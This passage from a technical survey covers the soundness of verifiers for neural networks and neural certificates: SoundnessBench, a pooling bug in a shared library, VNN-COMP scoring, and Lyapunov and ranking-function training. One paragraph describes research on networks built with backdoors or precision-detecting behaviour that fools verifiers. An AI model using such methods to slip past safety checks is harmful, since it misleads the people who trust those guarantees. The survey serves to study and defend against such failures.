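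The other fault was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, computing the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read in far more data than that, which could overwrite other parts of memory. More proofs about lean-zip would not have helped, because the runtime is written in C++ and Lean's proofs assume that it stores data correctly.

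## Neural-network verifiers that approved networks with known counterexamples

A checker can also examine a learned component itself, instead of something the component has written. Neural-network verifiers take a trained network and a region of inputs, and try to prove that the network behaves as intended on every input in the region. Engineers want these proofs for safety-critical networks, such as those that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Most of these verifiers are meant to be sound, but several have approved networks with known counterexamples.

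### Robustness over a small box of inputs

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest one. A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can change the class the network picks, so researchers often try to verify that a network is robust to small changes. For an input x₀ with correct label y and a radius ε, the box around x₀ contains every input whose entries each differ from the matching entry of x₀ by at most ε. The margin is the score for y minus the highest other score. The network is robust on the box if the margin is positive for every input in it.

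Testing every input is impossible in practice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if each number could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be 3³⁰⁷² images to test.

### How bound propagation works

Most verifiers instead calculate a range for each neuron, starting from the ranges of the inputs and working through the network layer by layer. Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

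- a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), the score for the right class
- b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the score for the wrong class

Let x₀ be the point (1, 0.5) and let the radius be 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Therefore a is at least 1.3 and b is at most 0.7. The margin a − b is at least 0.6, so the verifier returns True.

With a radius of 0.3, the same method shows only that a is at least 0.9 and b is at most 1.1, so the margin is at least −0.2. This bound neither proves the property nor gives a counterexample. It combines the smallest a, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the largest b, which requires x₁ = 1.3, and no input has both. The smallest margin for any input in the box is 0.4.

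The verifier can return Unknown here, or it can split the box in two and check each half. If x₁ is at most 1, then a is at least 0.9 and b is at most 0.8. If x₁ is at least 1, then a is at least 1.2 and b is at most 1.1. The margin is at least 0.1 in both halves, so the property holds. This method is called branch and bound. Large networks may need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), does no splitting and returns Unknown whenever its bounds are not tight enough.

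A valid lower bound is never above the real minimum. A loose bound is further below the minimum than necessary, so it can prevent a proof but not cause a wrong one. A wrong proof requires a calculated bound above the real minimum, for example because of a programming error or a rounding error in the wrong direction.

### Networks trained to hide a counterexample

Such errors are hard to detect with ordinary test problems. Many verifiers begin with an attack, a quick search for a counterexample, and try to prove the property only if the attack fails. A problem with an easy counterexample therefore never reaches the proving code. If the property is hard and no tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether a verifier's approval is correct.

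Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this problem by training networks to have counterexamples that attacks cannot find. They generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers with random labels, and drew a box around each one with a radius of 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the inputs, they also chose a random point near a corner of the box and planted a counterexample there. The training then had two goals:

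- On each planted point, the wrong class should score higher than the right one, but only slightly. The training stops pushing once the lead reaches 0.01, because a larger lead makes the point easier to find.
- Everywhere else in the boxes, the network should be right. An attack called projected gradient descent starts from random points and repeatedly moves in a direction that reduces the margin. The network then learns to classify the points it reaches correctly.

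These goals conflict, and learning to resist the latest attack can undo what the network learned from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained each network on the results of up to 300 recent attacks at once. For comparison, they also trained four kinds of network using only the latest attack, and none of the planted counterexamples stayed hidden.

After training, they attacked each box much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a separate collection of attacks. They discarded a planted counterexample if these attacks found any counterexample in its box, which left 206 of the 260 they had planted in 26 networks. The benchmark also includes 260 boxes with no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property fails.

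If a verifier returns True for any of the 206 boxes, its proof is wrong, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the planted point.

### Wrong proofs by three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou (2023 and 2024 versions) with a limit of 100 seconds per property. The table shows every network on which any of them gave a wrong proof. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT can split either the range of a neuron or the range of an input. Where the two methods gave different results, the table lists the result for neuron splitting first.

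| Network | Hidden counterexamples | Alpha-beta-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 or 6 | 9 or 3 | 0 |
| Tanh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The original results are percentages, and the 100 per cent for alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the network in the first row is based on a single property. The nine properties in the second row are better evidence of a bug.

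PyRAT and Marabou 2024 gave no wrong proofs, but the versions that Zhou and colleagues tested did not support the benchmark's vision transformers. They also proved nothing about the average-pooling and tanh networks, even for boxes without a planted counterexample, so the lack of wrong proofs on these networks is weak evidence of soundness. It is stronger evidence on the simpler convolutional networks, where both verifiers proved some properties.

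The benchmark can also miss bugs. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding a bug to alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT that made the ranges they calculated too narrow. On four networks, the ranges had to shrink by 26 to 50 per cent before either tool gave a wrong proof. With a smaller error, the ranges were probably still too wide to prove the property, so the tool returned Unknown and the bug stayed hidden.

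### A pooling bug in shared code

The wrong proofs by alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools calculate bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library from the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN, and the library mishandled average pooling.

An average-pooling layer slides a window over a grid of numbers and outputs the average inside the window at each position. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. In a row of five numbers, a window of width three with a stride of one gives three averages (positions 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5), but with a stride of three only the first fits.

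Auto_LiRPA calculated bounds as if the stride always equaled the kernel size. When they differed, the bounds did not hold for the actual layer, and the library gave no warning. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

With neuron splitting, the two verifiers agreed on all ten affected properties and were wrong each time. A user who did not know about the planted counterexamples could have taken this agreement as strong evidence. NeuralSAT's own search method did not help because both searches relied on the same faulty bounds. The Lean4Lean kernel inherited a bug from Lean's official kernel in a similar way.

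The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspect a problem in how Marabou interacts with part of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks in floating point

A verifier with no programming errors can still give a misleading True, because most verification methods reason about real numbers while computers run networks in floating point. Floating point keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, it can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

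(1 + 100000000) − 100000000 = 0,

although the exact answer is 1. The order matters too, since 1 + (100000000 − 100000000) gives 1.

Suppose a network calculates its margin as (1 + 100000000) − 100000000 − 0.5. Over the real numbers, the margin is 0.5, and a verifier correctly proves that it is above zero. When the network runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the margin is −0.5 and it picks the wrong class. The proof assumes real-number arithmetic, which the computer doesn't use, just as the proof about Math.abs assumed that Java's int was unbounded.

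The verifier also rounds its own calculations, which can push a lower bound too high. It may then wrongly return True, even for the idealised network that computes with real numbers.

Researchers have exploited both kinds of error. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) trained robust networks on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets and constructed images that the networks misclassified despite a verifier's guarantee. It also fooled CROWN, a method that uses bound propagation, by changing the network as well as the image. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) used rounding errors to build networks with a backdoor that a verifier missed.

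Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds on the exact output, even though the verifier calculates in floating point. A practically sound verifier gives correct bounds on what the deployed network will output, including on hardware that may add numbers in a different order each time. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A network could detect the order by computing the sum above, which gives 0 or 1 depending on the order. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks.

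These last attacks work only on networks designed for them. An honestly trained network whose margin is far larger than any rounding error is unlikely to be affected. The attacks matter more when a user gets a network from a stranger and relies on the verifier to show that it is safe.

### Soundness at VNN-COMP

Neural-network verifiers have competed annually in VNN-COMP since 2020. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they count a verdict that a property holds as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A wrong verdict can therefore earn points if no tool finds one.

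In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned True for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had contributed the benchmark after removing properties for which an attack found a counterexample, and no participant could refute Marabou's results. According to Zhou and colleagues, those results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In the 2025 competition, the best tool proved only 125 of the benchmark's 200 properties.

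The organisers of the 2025 competition therefore scored two benchmarks with known answers, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One translated 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks. The other was a new version of SoundnessBench with 50 properties, all false. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one, a penalty that discourages guessing about as strongly as SV-COMP's do.

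On the new SoundnessBench, alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and returned True 12 times, while CORA found none and returned True 18 times. All 30 True answers were probably wrong. The organisers had noticed that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation on their own machine and one that allowed an error of up to a millionth. The 30 True answers earned points under the exact rule but lost 150 points each when the error was allowed.

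The table shows the number of incorrect results under each rule in the main part of the competition, including False answers without a valid counterexample.

| Verifier | Exact rule | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox had the most errors because its True results are not designed to be sound. It samples many inputs, looks for the most extreme outputs, and returns True if it finds no violation among them.

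On a set of 200 image-classification properties, NNV came first under the exact rule and last under the rule with a tolerance. It answered True for 190 of the properties, and alpha-beta-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. With the tolerance, NNV lost points for 19 answers. For some large networks, NNV uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these answers.

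A tolerance can also penalise a correct proof. If the smallest margin in a box is a ten-millionth above zero, the property holds, but the tolerance would allow an input with that margin to count as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules in 2026 for this reason. An input must now lie exactly inside the box, and a fixed version of the software calculates the network's output. Only an exact violation can refute another tool's True. A violation that holds only to within one ten-thousandth earns full points but refutes nothing, so two tools that give contradictory answers to a borderline question can both earn points.

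The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, makes independent tests of soundness more important. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Users of such a tool have to consider bugs in code that a language model wrote, as well as faults in the network being verified.

### Remedies and their costs

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which is called outward rounding. In the example with 32-bit numbers, 1 + 100,000,000 becomes a range from 100,000,000 to 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 leaves a range from 0 to 8, which includes the exact answer, 1. Subtracting 0.5 then gives a margin between −0.5 and 7.5, so the verifier answers Unknown. Wider ranges lead to more Unknown answers and more splitting. PyRAT can use faster graphics processors to handle large networks, but its developers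 claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Outward rounding does not guarantee anything about a deployed network that adds in a different order from the verifier. If the verifier does the subtraction first, it gets exactly 1 without rounding and proves the margin is 0.5, but a deployed network that does the addition first gets −0.5. This is why Szász and colleagues argue that interval methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

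To cover the deployed network, the verifier has to model the arithmetic that network uses, including its precision and the order of operations. The proof applies only to that setup, and a new processor or software library may require a new proof. If the order can vary, the proof has to cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to achieve computationally. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks, which can work with whole numbers and so avoid floating-point rounding. Whole numbers add up to the same sum in any order as long as the sum does not overflow, but quantizing changes the network and may make it less accurate.

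Programming errors need a different remedy. A proof-producing verifier supplies a certificate with each True. For the two-neuron network with a radius of 0.3, the certificate could record the split at x₁ = 1 and the bounds for each half. A separate checker would confirm that the halves cover the whole box and recalculate the bounds with exact fractions. These checks would expose a missing piece of the box or a bound that was too high, whatever had caused the error. They would also expose the pooling bug if the checker's own definition of the layer was right.

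These certificates can be large when a proof needs many splits. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing methods are tied to particular verifiers, so they cannot test most other tools. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring a proof with every True result as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. Even an exact certificate about real numbers would not cover the difference between the idealised network and the deployed one.

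### What a correct True covers

When a verifier correctly returns True, the result covers one network, one region of inputs and one property. Retraining changes the network's weights, so the old proof no longer applies. Converting the network to another format can cause a similar problem. Developers often build a network in PyTorch, export it to the ONNX format, and give the exported file to the verifier. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that what the network computes can change at each step, so the proof may be about one network while the system runs another. To avoid this, it defines the network once in Lean and uses that definition for both execution and verification.

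A proof about one image does not apply to the next, so each new image needs its own. Ladner and colleagues report figures for a network that classified 57.19 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 35.49 per cent of the images, alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that the network was correct throughout a box of radius 8/255 around the image. The second figure is an average over 10,000 separate verification problems. Each box also covers only small changes to individual pixels, so it may not include the same object seen from a slightly different angle.

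The property being verified can also be wrong. If someone has labelled a picture of a wolf as a dog, a verdict of True proves that the network reliably makes the same mistake. For text, even describing the right region is hard. One VNN-COMP benchmark converts a sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of numbers, then takes the smallest box that contains them all. A verdict of True covers everything in the box, but another rewording with the same meaning may fall outside it.

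The region can be larger than a small box around one example. A network that serves as a safety certificate for a control system, for instance, has to satisfy its property in every state the system might be in.

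## Neural networks as certificates of stability and termination

An engineer who builds a drone controller wants proof that the drone will settle into a steady hover without hitting anything, and a programmer may want proof that a loop ends. A standard way to prove such claims is to find a function, called a certificate, that assigns a number to each state, and to show that the number changes in the right way at every step. Certificates are hard to find, so researchers now often train a neural network to serve as one and use a solver to check it.

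### Lyapunov, barrier and ranking functions

The state of a system is everything that determines what it does next, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The system's dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, and an equilibrium is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. The table gives the conditions for systems whose state changes in discrete steps.

| Certificate | What it proves | Conditions |
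|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function V | The system settles at an equilibrium | V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and every step from another state lowers V |
| Barrier function B | The system never enters an unsafe region | B is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and no step takes B from zero or above to below zero |
| Ranking function r | A loop ends | r stays above a fixed bound while the loop runs, and every pass lowers r by at least a fixed amount |

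Consider a system that replaces a number x with 0.5x at every step, and let V(x) = x². V is zero at the equilibrium, x = 0, and positive everywhere else. After one step V is (0.5x)² = 0.25x², a change of −0.75x², which is negative unless x is already 0. Starting from x = 8, V goes from 64 to 16, 4 and 1. V keeps shrinking towards zero, so x must approach 0 too. We can therefore prove a claim about an endless run by examining only a single step. For a system that moves continuously at a rate f(x), the matching condition is that ∇V(x) · f(x), the rate at which V changes along the motion, is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

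Now suppose the same system starts between −1 and 1, and any x of size 2 or more is unsafe. The function B(x) = 1 − x² is at least zero at every starting state and at most −3 at every unsafe state. If B(x) is at least zero, then x² is at most 1, so after a step B is 1 − 0.25x², which is at least 0.75. The system therefore never becomes unsafe. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) uses the same argument for continuous motion to show that a system cannot leave the set where B is at least zero. This set corresponds to an inductive loop invariant.

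A loop that subtracts 2 from x while x is positive has the ranking function r(x) = x, since r is above zero whenever the body runs and each pass lowers it by 2. From 7, x goes to 5, 3, 1 and −1, and the loop ends after four passes. A real-valued ranking function must fall by at least some fixed amount on each pass, because a loop that halved a positive real x instead would lower x every time without reaching zero, and would run forever.

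### Training with counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, describe a training cycle that many later systems share:

1. Sample some states and train the network to reduce a loss, which adds up its violations of the conditions at those states. For a Lyapunov function, a state x contributes max(0, −V(x)) plus max(0, the rate of change of V at x), and the loss also includes V(0)².
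2. Have a solver search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the samples and train again.
4. If the solver proves that none exists, stop and accept the network.

Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The training procedure is the proposer, the network is the candidate and the solver is the checker. Abate (2025) calls the results neural proofs in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*.

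A loss of zero shows only that the network meets the conditions at the sampled states. *Neural Termination Analysis* (Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert, 2021) illustrates the problem with a loop on whole numbers that replaces x with −2x + 10 while x is positive. If x starts at 5 or more, the loop ends after one pass, and r(x) = max(x, 0) falls on that pass. A training set without the starting values 1 to 4 would therefore give this r a loss of zero. But a pass that starts at x = 1 raises both x and r to 8. A solver searching for a pass on which r does not fall would return x = 1, 2 or 3.

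A True from a sound solver covers every state in the region, including those nobody sampled. A False refutes only the candidate, so the claim about the system may still be true. The loop in the example ends from every starting value, even though r fails to prove it. Until some candidate passes, the answer to the original question is Unknown.

### Solvers that allow a small error

Lyapunov conditions often contain functions such as sine, and no algorithm can decide every formula over the real numbers that contains sine. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, showed that the problem becomes decidable for bounded variables if the solver may make a small error in one direction. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and a delta-complete solver returns one of two answers:

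- "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution. This answer is exact.
- "Delta-sat" means that a slightly weakened formula has a solution. In the weakened formula, a quantity that had to be at least zero only has to be at least −δ.

For the system that halves x, a state violates the decrease condition if −0.75x² is at least zero. No state between 0.05 and 1 violates it. If δ is 0.01, however, the weakened formula requires only that −0.75x² be at least −0.01. The state x = 0.1 satisfies this because it gives −0.0075. The solver can therefore return "delta-sat" with the state 0.1, even though V is a correct certificate.

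An "unsat" for the violation justifies the verdict True, while a "delta-sat" justifies only Unknown. If an exact calculation at the returned state confirms the violation, the verdict becomes False. Chang and colleagues point out that a spurious counterexample does not harm soundness during training, because it only adds another sample. Gao and colleagues argue that "delta-sat" is also useful in itself, since a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice.

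The solver dReal works this way. Its "unsat" is exact only if dReal itself has no bugs. Some verifiers have approved networks with known counterexamples, which is a reason not to assume that dReal is bug-free. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal can write out logical proofs of its answers, and a proof assistant can check those proofs.

Some networks can be checked exactly. A network built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, is linear on each of many small regions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that such a network meets if and only if it is a valid barrier function, so a failed check proves that the candidate is invalid.

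### The excluded neighbourhood of the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V and its rate of change are both zero, so the search for violations has to exclude that point. Close to it, both are so small that a solver cannot reliably tell them from zero. In the example with δ = 0.01, every x within about 0.115 of zero satisfies the weakened formula. If the search excludes all x with |x| < 0.12, the weakened formula has no solution and the solver must return "unsat".

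The size of the excluded region around the equilibrium varies widely. Chang and colleagues left out states within 0.2 of the equilibrium for a pendulum. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) give a radius of about 0.01 for the tool LyZNet, 0.0001 for Fossil and 0.000001 for their own tool, Hyperlyve.

With a hole around the equilibrium, the check proves something weaker than convergence. In a continuous system, V falls until the state enters the hole, where the state might circle forever without reaching the equilibrium. If the state leaves the hole, V starts to fall again from a value no higher than its maximum on the hole's edge, so the state stays within the smallest set of the form "V is at most c" that contains the hole. In a system that moves in steps, a single step could jump from the hole to outside this set, so steps that start in the hole need their own check.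 Staying within the set is enough for many purposes, such as keeping a drone within a millimetre of its target.

To prove full convergence, one can add a separate argument about the hole. Near an equilibrium, a linear approximation of the dynamics often has a quadratic Lyapunov function, which also works for the true dynamics in some small neighbourhood. If that neighbourhood contains the hole, the two proofs together establish full convergence.

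### Early results for controllers and programs

Chang and colleagues trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together for four systems: a pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a hovering ducted fan and a two-link robot. Checking took between 0.6 and 8 per cent as long as training. They report regions of attraction (sets of starting states from which the system is certain to settle) 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of a standard linear method. But they relaxed the conditions slightly at the end for the fan and the robot to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the guarantee for those two systems is weaker than the one the theorem describes.

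Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert applied the idea to Java loops with a tool called νTerm. It records up to 1,000 runs of a program, trains a network with about seven neurons, and has the solver Z3 check the result. One example is a loop that adds 1 to x while x < y or x < z. No linear function of the variables is a ranking function for it, but max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0) is, and a network with two ReLU neurons can represent this exactly.

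The table shows how many programs each tool proved to terminate within 60 seconds. The figures for νTerm are averages over five runs.

| Tool | 110 existing programs | 14 programs written for the study |
|---|---|---|
| νTerm | 84.2 | 13 |
| AProVE | 98 | 3 |
| Ultimate | 95 | 1 |
| DynamiTe | 77 | 7 |

On the existing programs, νTerm did worse than two of the three conventional tools. Its advantage was on loops with nonlinear conditions or conditions joined by "or", which the researchers chose to show the tools' strengths and weaknesses. They also left out programs that never end, so the test could not have exposed a wrong proof.

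Some failures came from the checker. In one loop, i and j are always equal at the start of each pass, so training may produce 100 − j as easily as 100 − i. Both are correct, but Z3 cannot confirm 100 − j unless someone supplies the invariant i = j.

Language models can propose ranking functions too. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) introduces a system that returns failed candidates to the model for revision, much as other systems do with loop invariants.

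### Neural model checking

Hardware engineers need to prove that certain events keep happening, for example that a buffer controller will fill and empty its buffer forever. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, prove such properties with ranking functions. They combine the circuit with a small automaton that watches for violations, and mark some of the automaton's states so that a run violates the property only if it visits marked states infinitely often. The ranking function must fall on every step from a marked state and never rise on any other step. Because it cannot fall infinitely often, no run can visit marked states infinitely often.

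In their buffer example, a counter rises from 0 to 7, falls back to 0 and starts again. The network's output is one more than the number of clock cycles until the buffer is next full. This output drops by 1 on every cycle when the buffer is not full, which shows that the buffer cannot stay below full forever.

After training, the researchers convert the network to whole-number arithmetic and check the result with the solver Bitwuzla. This avoids the gap between real numbers and floating point that affects other verified networks. The certificate never has to run on a device, so Bitwuzla checks exactly the function the proof needs, whatever rounding happened during training. Bitwuzla remains in the trusted base, and it is one of the solvers in which Philipp found wrong "unsat" answers.

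The method solved 180 of 194 tasks with a limit of five hours each, compared with 156 for a leading commercial tool, 117 for the academic tool nuXmv, and 57 for ABC, another academic tool. The tasks are variations on only ten circuit designs, so results on other designs could differ considerably. On one design, a VGA controller, training never reached zero loss, and the method solved none of the ten tasks while the commercial tool solved all of them. On another, the conventional tools finished in under a second, while the neural method took minutes.

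Only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample, because the random runs already covered most unusual cases. Checking took longer than training on 97 per cent of the tasks, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues extend the approach to safety properties, which require an inductive invariant instead of a ranking function.

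### Larger control systems

The computation needed to check a controller usually grows quickly with the number of state variables. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, reduce it by training networks that are easier to verify. They divide the region into small boxes and train on the bounds that a verifier calculates for each box, instead of on violations at single points. They split a box whenever its bounds are too loose, as verifiers do in branch and bound. After training, they give the boxes to the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which finishes the proof.

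Their largest system is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to estimate its own state from its sensors, which brings the system to eight dimensions. The previous best method took 8.9 hours to verify a controller for it. Theirs took 0.8 hours and certified a region of attraction 164 times larger. The new region fills only about a thousandth of the volume of the box they examined, but it is less restrictive than that fraction suggests, because in eight dimensions a region about 43 per cent as wide as the box in every direction has roughly that volume.

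The training goal has to include the size of the region. Shi and colleagues' decrease condition applies only to states where V is below a threshold, so a network could meet it vacuously by making V large almost everywhere. They add a penalty to prevent this. They also mention a 2023 result for a vertical take-off aircraft. Other researchers found a fault in the implementation, and the training no longer worked after they fixed it.

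Hyperlyve uses ReLU networks and checks each linear region separately. Within a region ∇V is constant, so the verifier only has to bound the dynamics. The table shows the time in seconds to train and verify a certificate, with a limit of one hour.

| System | Dimensions | Fossil | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 703 | 11 |
| Robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | timed out | 3,194 |
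| Epidemic in a network | 5 | 112 | 10 |
| Epidemic in a network | 7 | 642, in 4 of 5 runs | 13 |
| Epidemic in a network | 10 | timed out | 77 |

The robot arm took about 40 times as long as the ten-dimensional epidemic model, so the number of dimensions is a poor guide to difficulty when the dynamics include a large neural controller. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

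They describe a system that passes their test as stable throughout the box they check, but the conditions alone do not establish this. V can fall at every point in the box while the state moves out of the box to where V has not been checked. This happens in one of their test systems, where x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂ at the rate −x₂, in a box from −10 to 10. Starting from (1, 9), x₁ reaches about 330 before it comes back. This system is known to settle from every starting state, but the check inside the box does not prove it. Apart from the tiny hole, the check does guarantee a region of attraction in the sense of Chang and colleagues, which is a set of the form "V is at most c" that fits inside the box.

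### Certificates checked only by sampling

When a system is too large for a solver, researchers sometimes test the conditions at many random states. If a million independent random states contain no violation, we can be 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than about three millionths of the region's volume, but there could still be a small area of violations. In an eight-dimensional box, an area one tenth as wide as the box in every direction takes up a hundred-millionth of the volume, and a million samples have only about a 1 per cent chance of hitting it. The system might still reach that area from many starting states.

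The confidence also depends on using fresh samples, since the network has learned to satisfy the conditions at the old ones. Repeated attempts reduce that confidence further, as they do with any unsound checker.

*SCORE* (2026) searches for the worst states using random exploration guided by gradients, then applies extreme value theory, which estimates from the largest values in a sample how far the true maximum may lie beyond them. The estimate relies on assumptions about unobserved values, so the result is still not a proof. In one experiment, the method handled a system with 500 dimensions, while methods that combine neural networks with SMT solvers failed beyond 2 and an algebraic method reached its limit at 20. But that system was linear, and ordinary linear algebra can find an exact quadratic Lyapunov function for a stable linear system of this size. The experiment therefore shows that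 the method can run on large systems, but not that it is reliable on large nonlinear ones, where an exact answer is unavailable.

*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) describes some of its own tests as numerical evidence rather than a verified certificate, and notes that high-dimensional systems are still difficult for both dReal and alpha-beta-CROWN.

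### Differences between the model and the real system

Even when a sound checker returns True, the result applies only to the dynamics encoded in the formula. For example, νTerm proves termination for a loop that starts a at 0 and adds 1 to it as long as a\*a\*4 is at most n. With unbounded integers the loop ends, because 4a² eventually exceeds n. In Java, if n is the largest int, the loop never ends, because no int can exceed n, even when the multiplication overflows. As with Math.abs, the proof assumes unbounded integers, but the program runs on fixed-width ones.

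Physical models are never exact, but a certificate can allow for an error if its maximum size is known. Suppose the real system moves from x to 0.5x + e, where e is an unknown disturbance of size at most 0.1. Then x² still falls whenever the size of x is above 0.2, so the state approaches the range from −0.2 to 0.2, although it may not settle at 0. If the disturbance is instead at most a tenth of the size of x, the next state is at most 0.6 times as large as x, and the system still converges to 0. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains certificates for disturbances whose size limit depends on the state, as in the second case, and tests them in simulations of six systems.

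When the dynamics are unknown, a second network can learn them from data. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) do this in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, then check the Lyapunov conditions with an SMT solver. The result applies to the real system only if the learned model's error has a reliable bound. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes such bounds based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change between data points. Finitely many measurements of an unknown system cannot establish such a constant, so it has to be assumed.

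The controller is part of the dynamics too. If retraining changes the controller so that the system moves from x to 1.1x instead of 0.5x, V(x) = x² rises by 0.21x² on every step and the state grows without limit. The old certificate does not guarantee stability under the new controller until a solver has checked the two together. It may still be a good first candidate, since a small change to the controller can leave V valid, in which case the engineer only needs to rerun the check, without retraining V.

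## Checkers that translate natural-language rules into logic

People write company policies, laws and contracts in ordinary language, which solvers cannot process. To check an answer against such rules, some systems have a language model translate both into logic and then run a solver on the result. The checker's trusted base then includes the model's translations. If the model mistranslates a rule or the answer, the checker's verdict can be wrong even though the solver is sound.

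The main commercial example is Automated Reasoning checks, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers to companies whose chatbots answer questions about company policies. An airline could use it to catch a chatbot that promises a refund the passenger is not owed. Amazon's researchers introduced the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), and a later version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed results.

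### From a policy document to a verdict

The service first turns the policy document into a policy model. It splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each one into variables and rules. Every variable has a type and an English description. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules. People can optionally review the rules and test them on sample questions.

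When a chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in Amazon's experiments) separately translate the exchange into premises, which are facts about the situation, and claims to check. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a full-time employee with 18 months' tenure who asks about parental leave. The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the chatbot's "yes" becomes the claim eligibleForParentalLeave = true. One rule grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months' tenure, so the claim follows.

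The service uses a solver to test whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, all three must agree. The service then returns one of seven verdicts for each claim. In the last column, the property is "the claim is true under the policy".

| Verdict | When the service returns it | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or its translation is too long | Unknown |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few translations agree | Unknown |
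| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The policy's variables cannot express the text | Unknown |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the rules | Unknown |
| INVALID | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false | False |
| VALID | The rules and premises imply the claim | True |
| SATISFIABLE | The rules and premises leave the claim open | Unknown |

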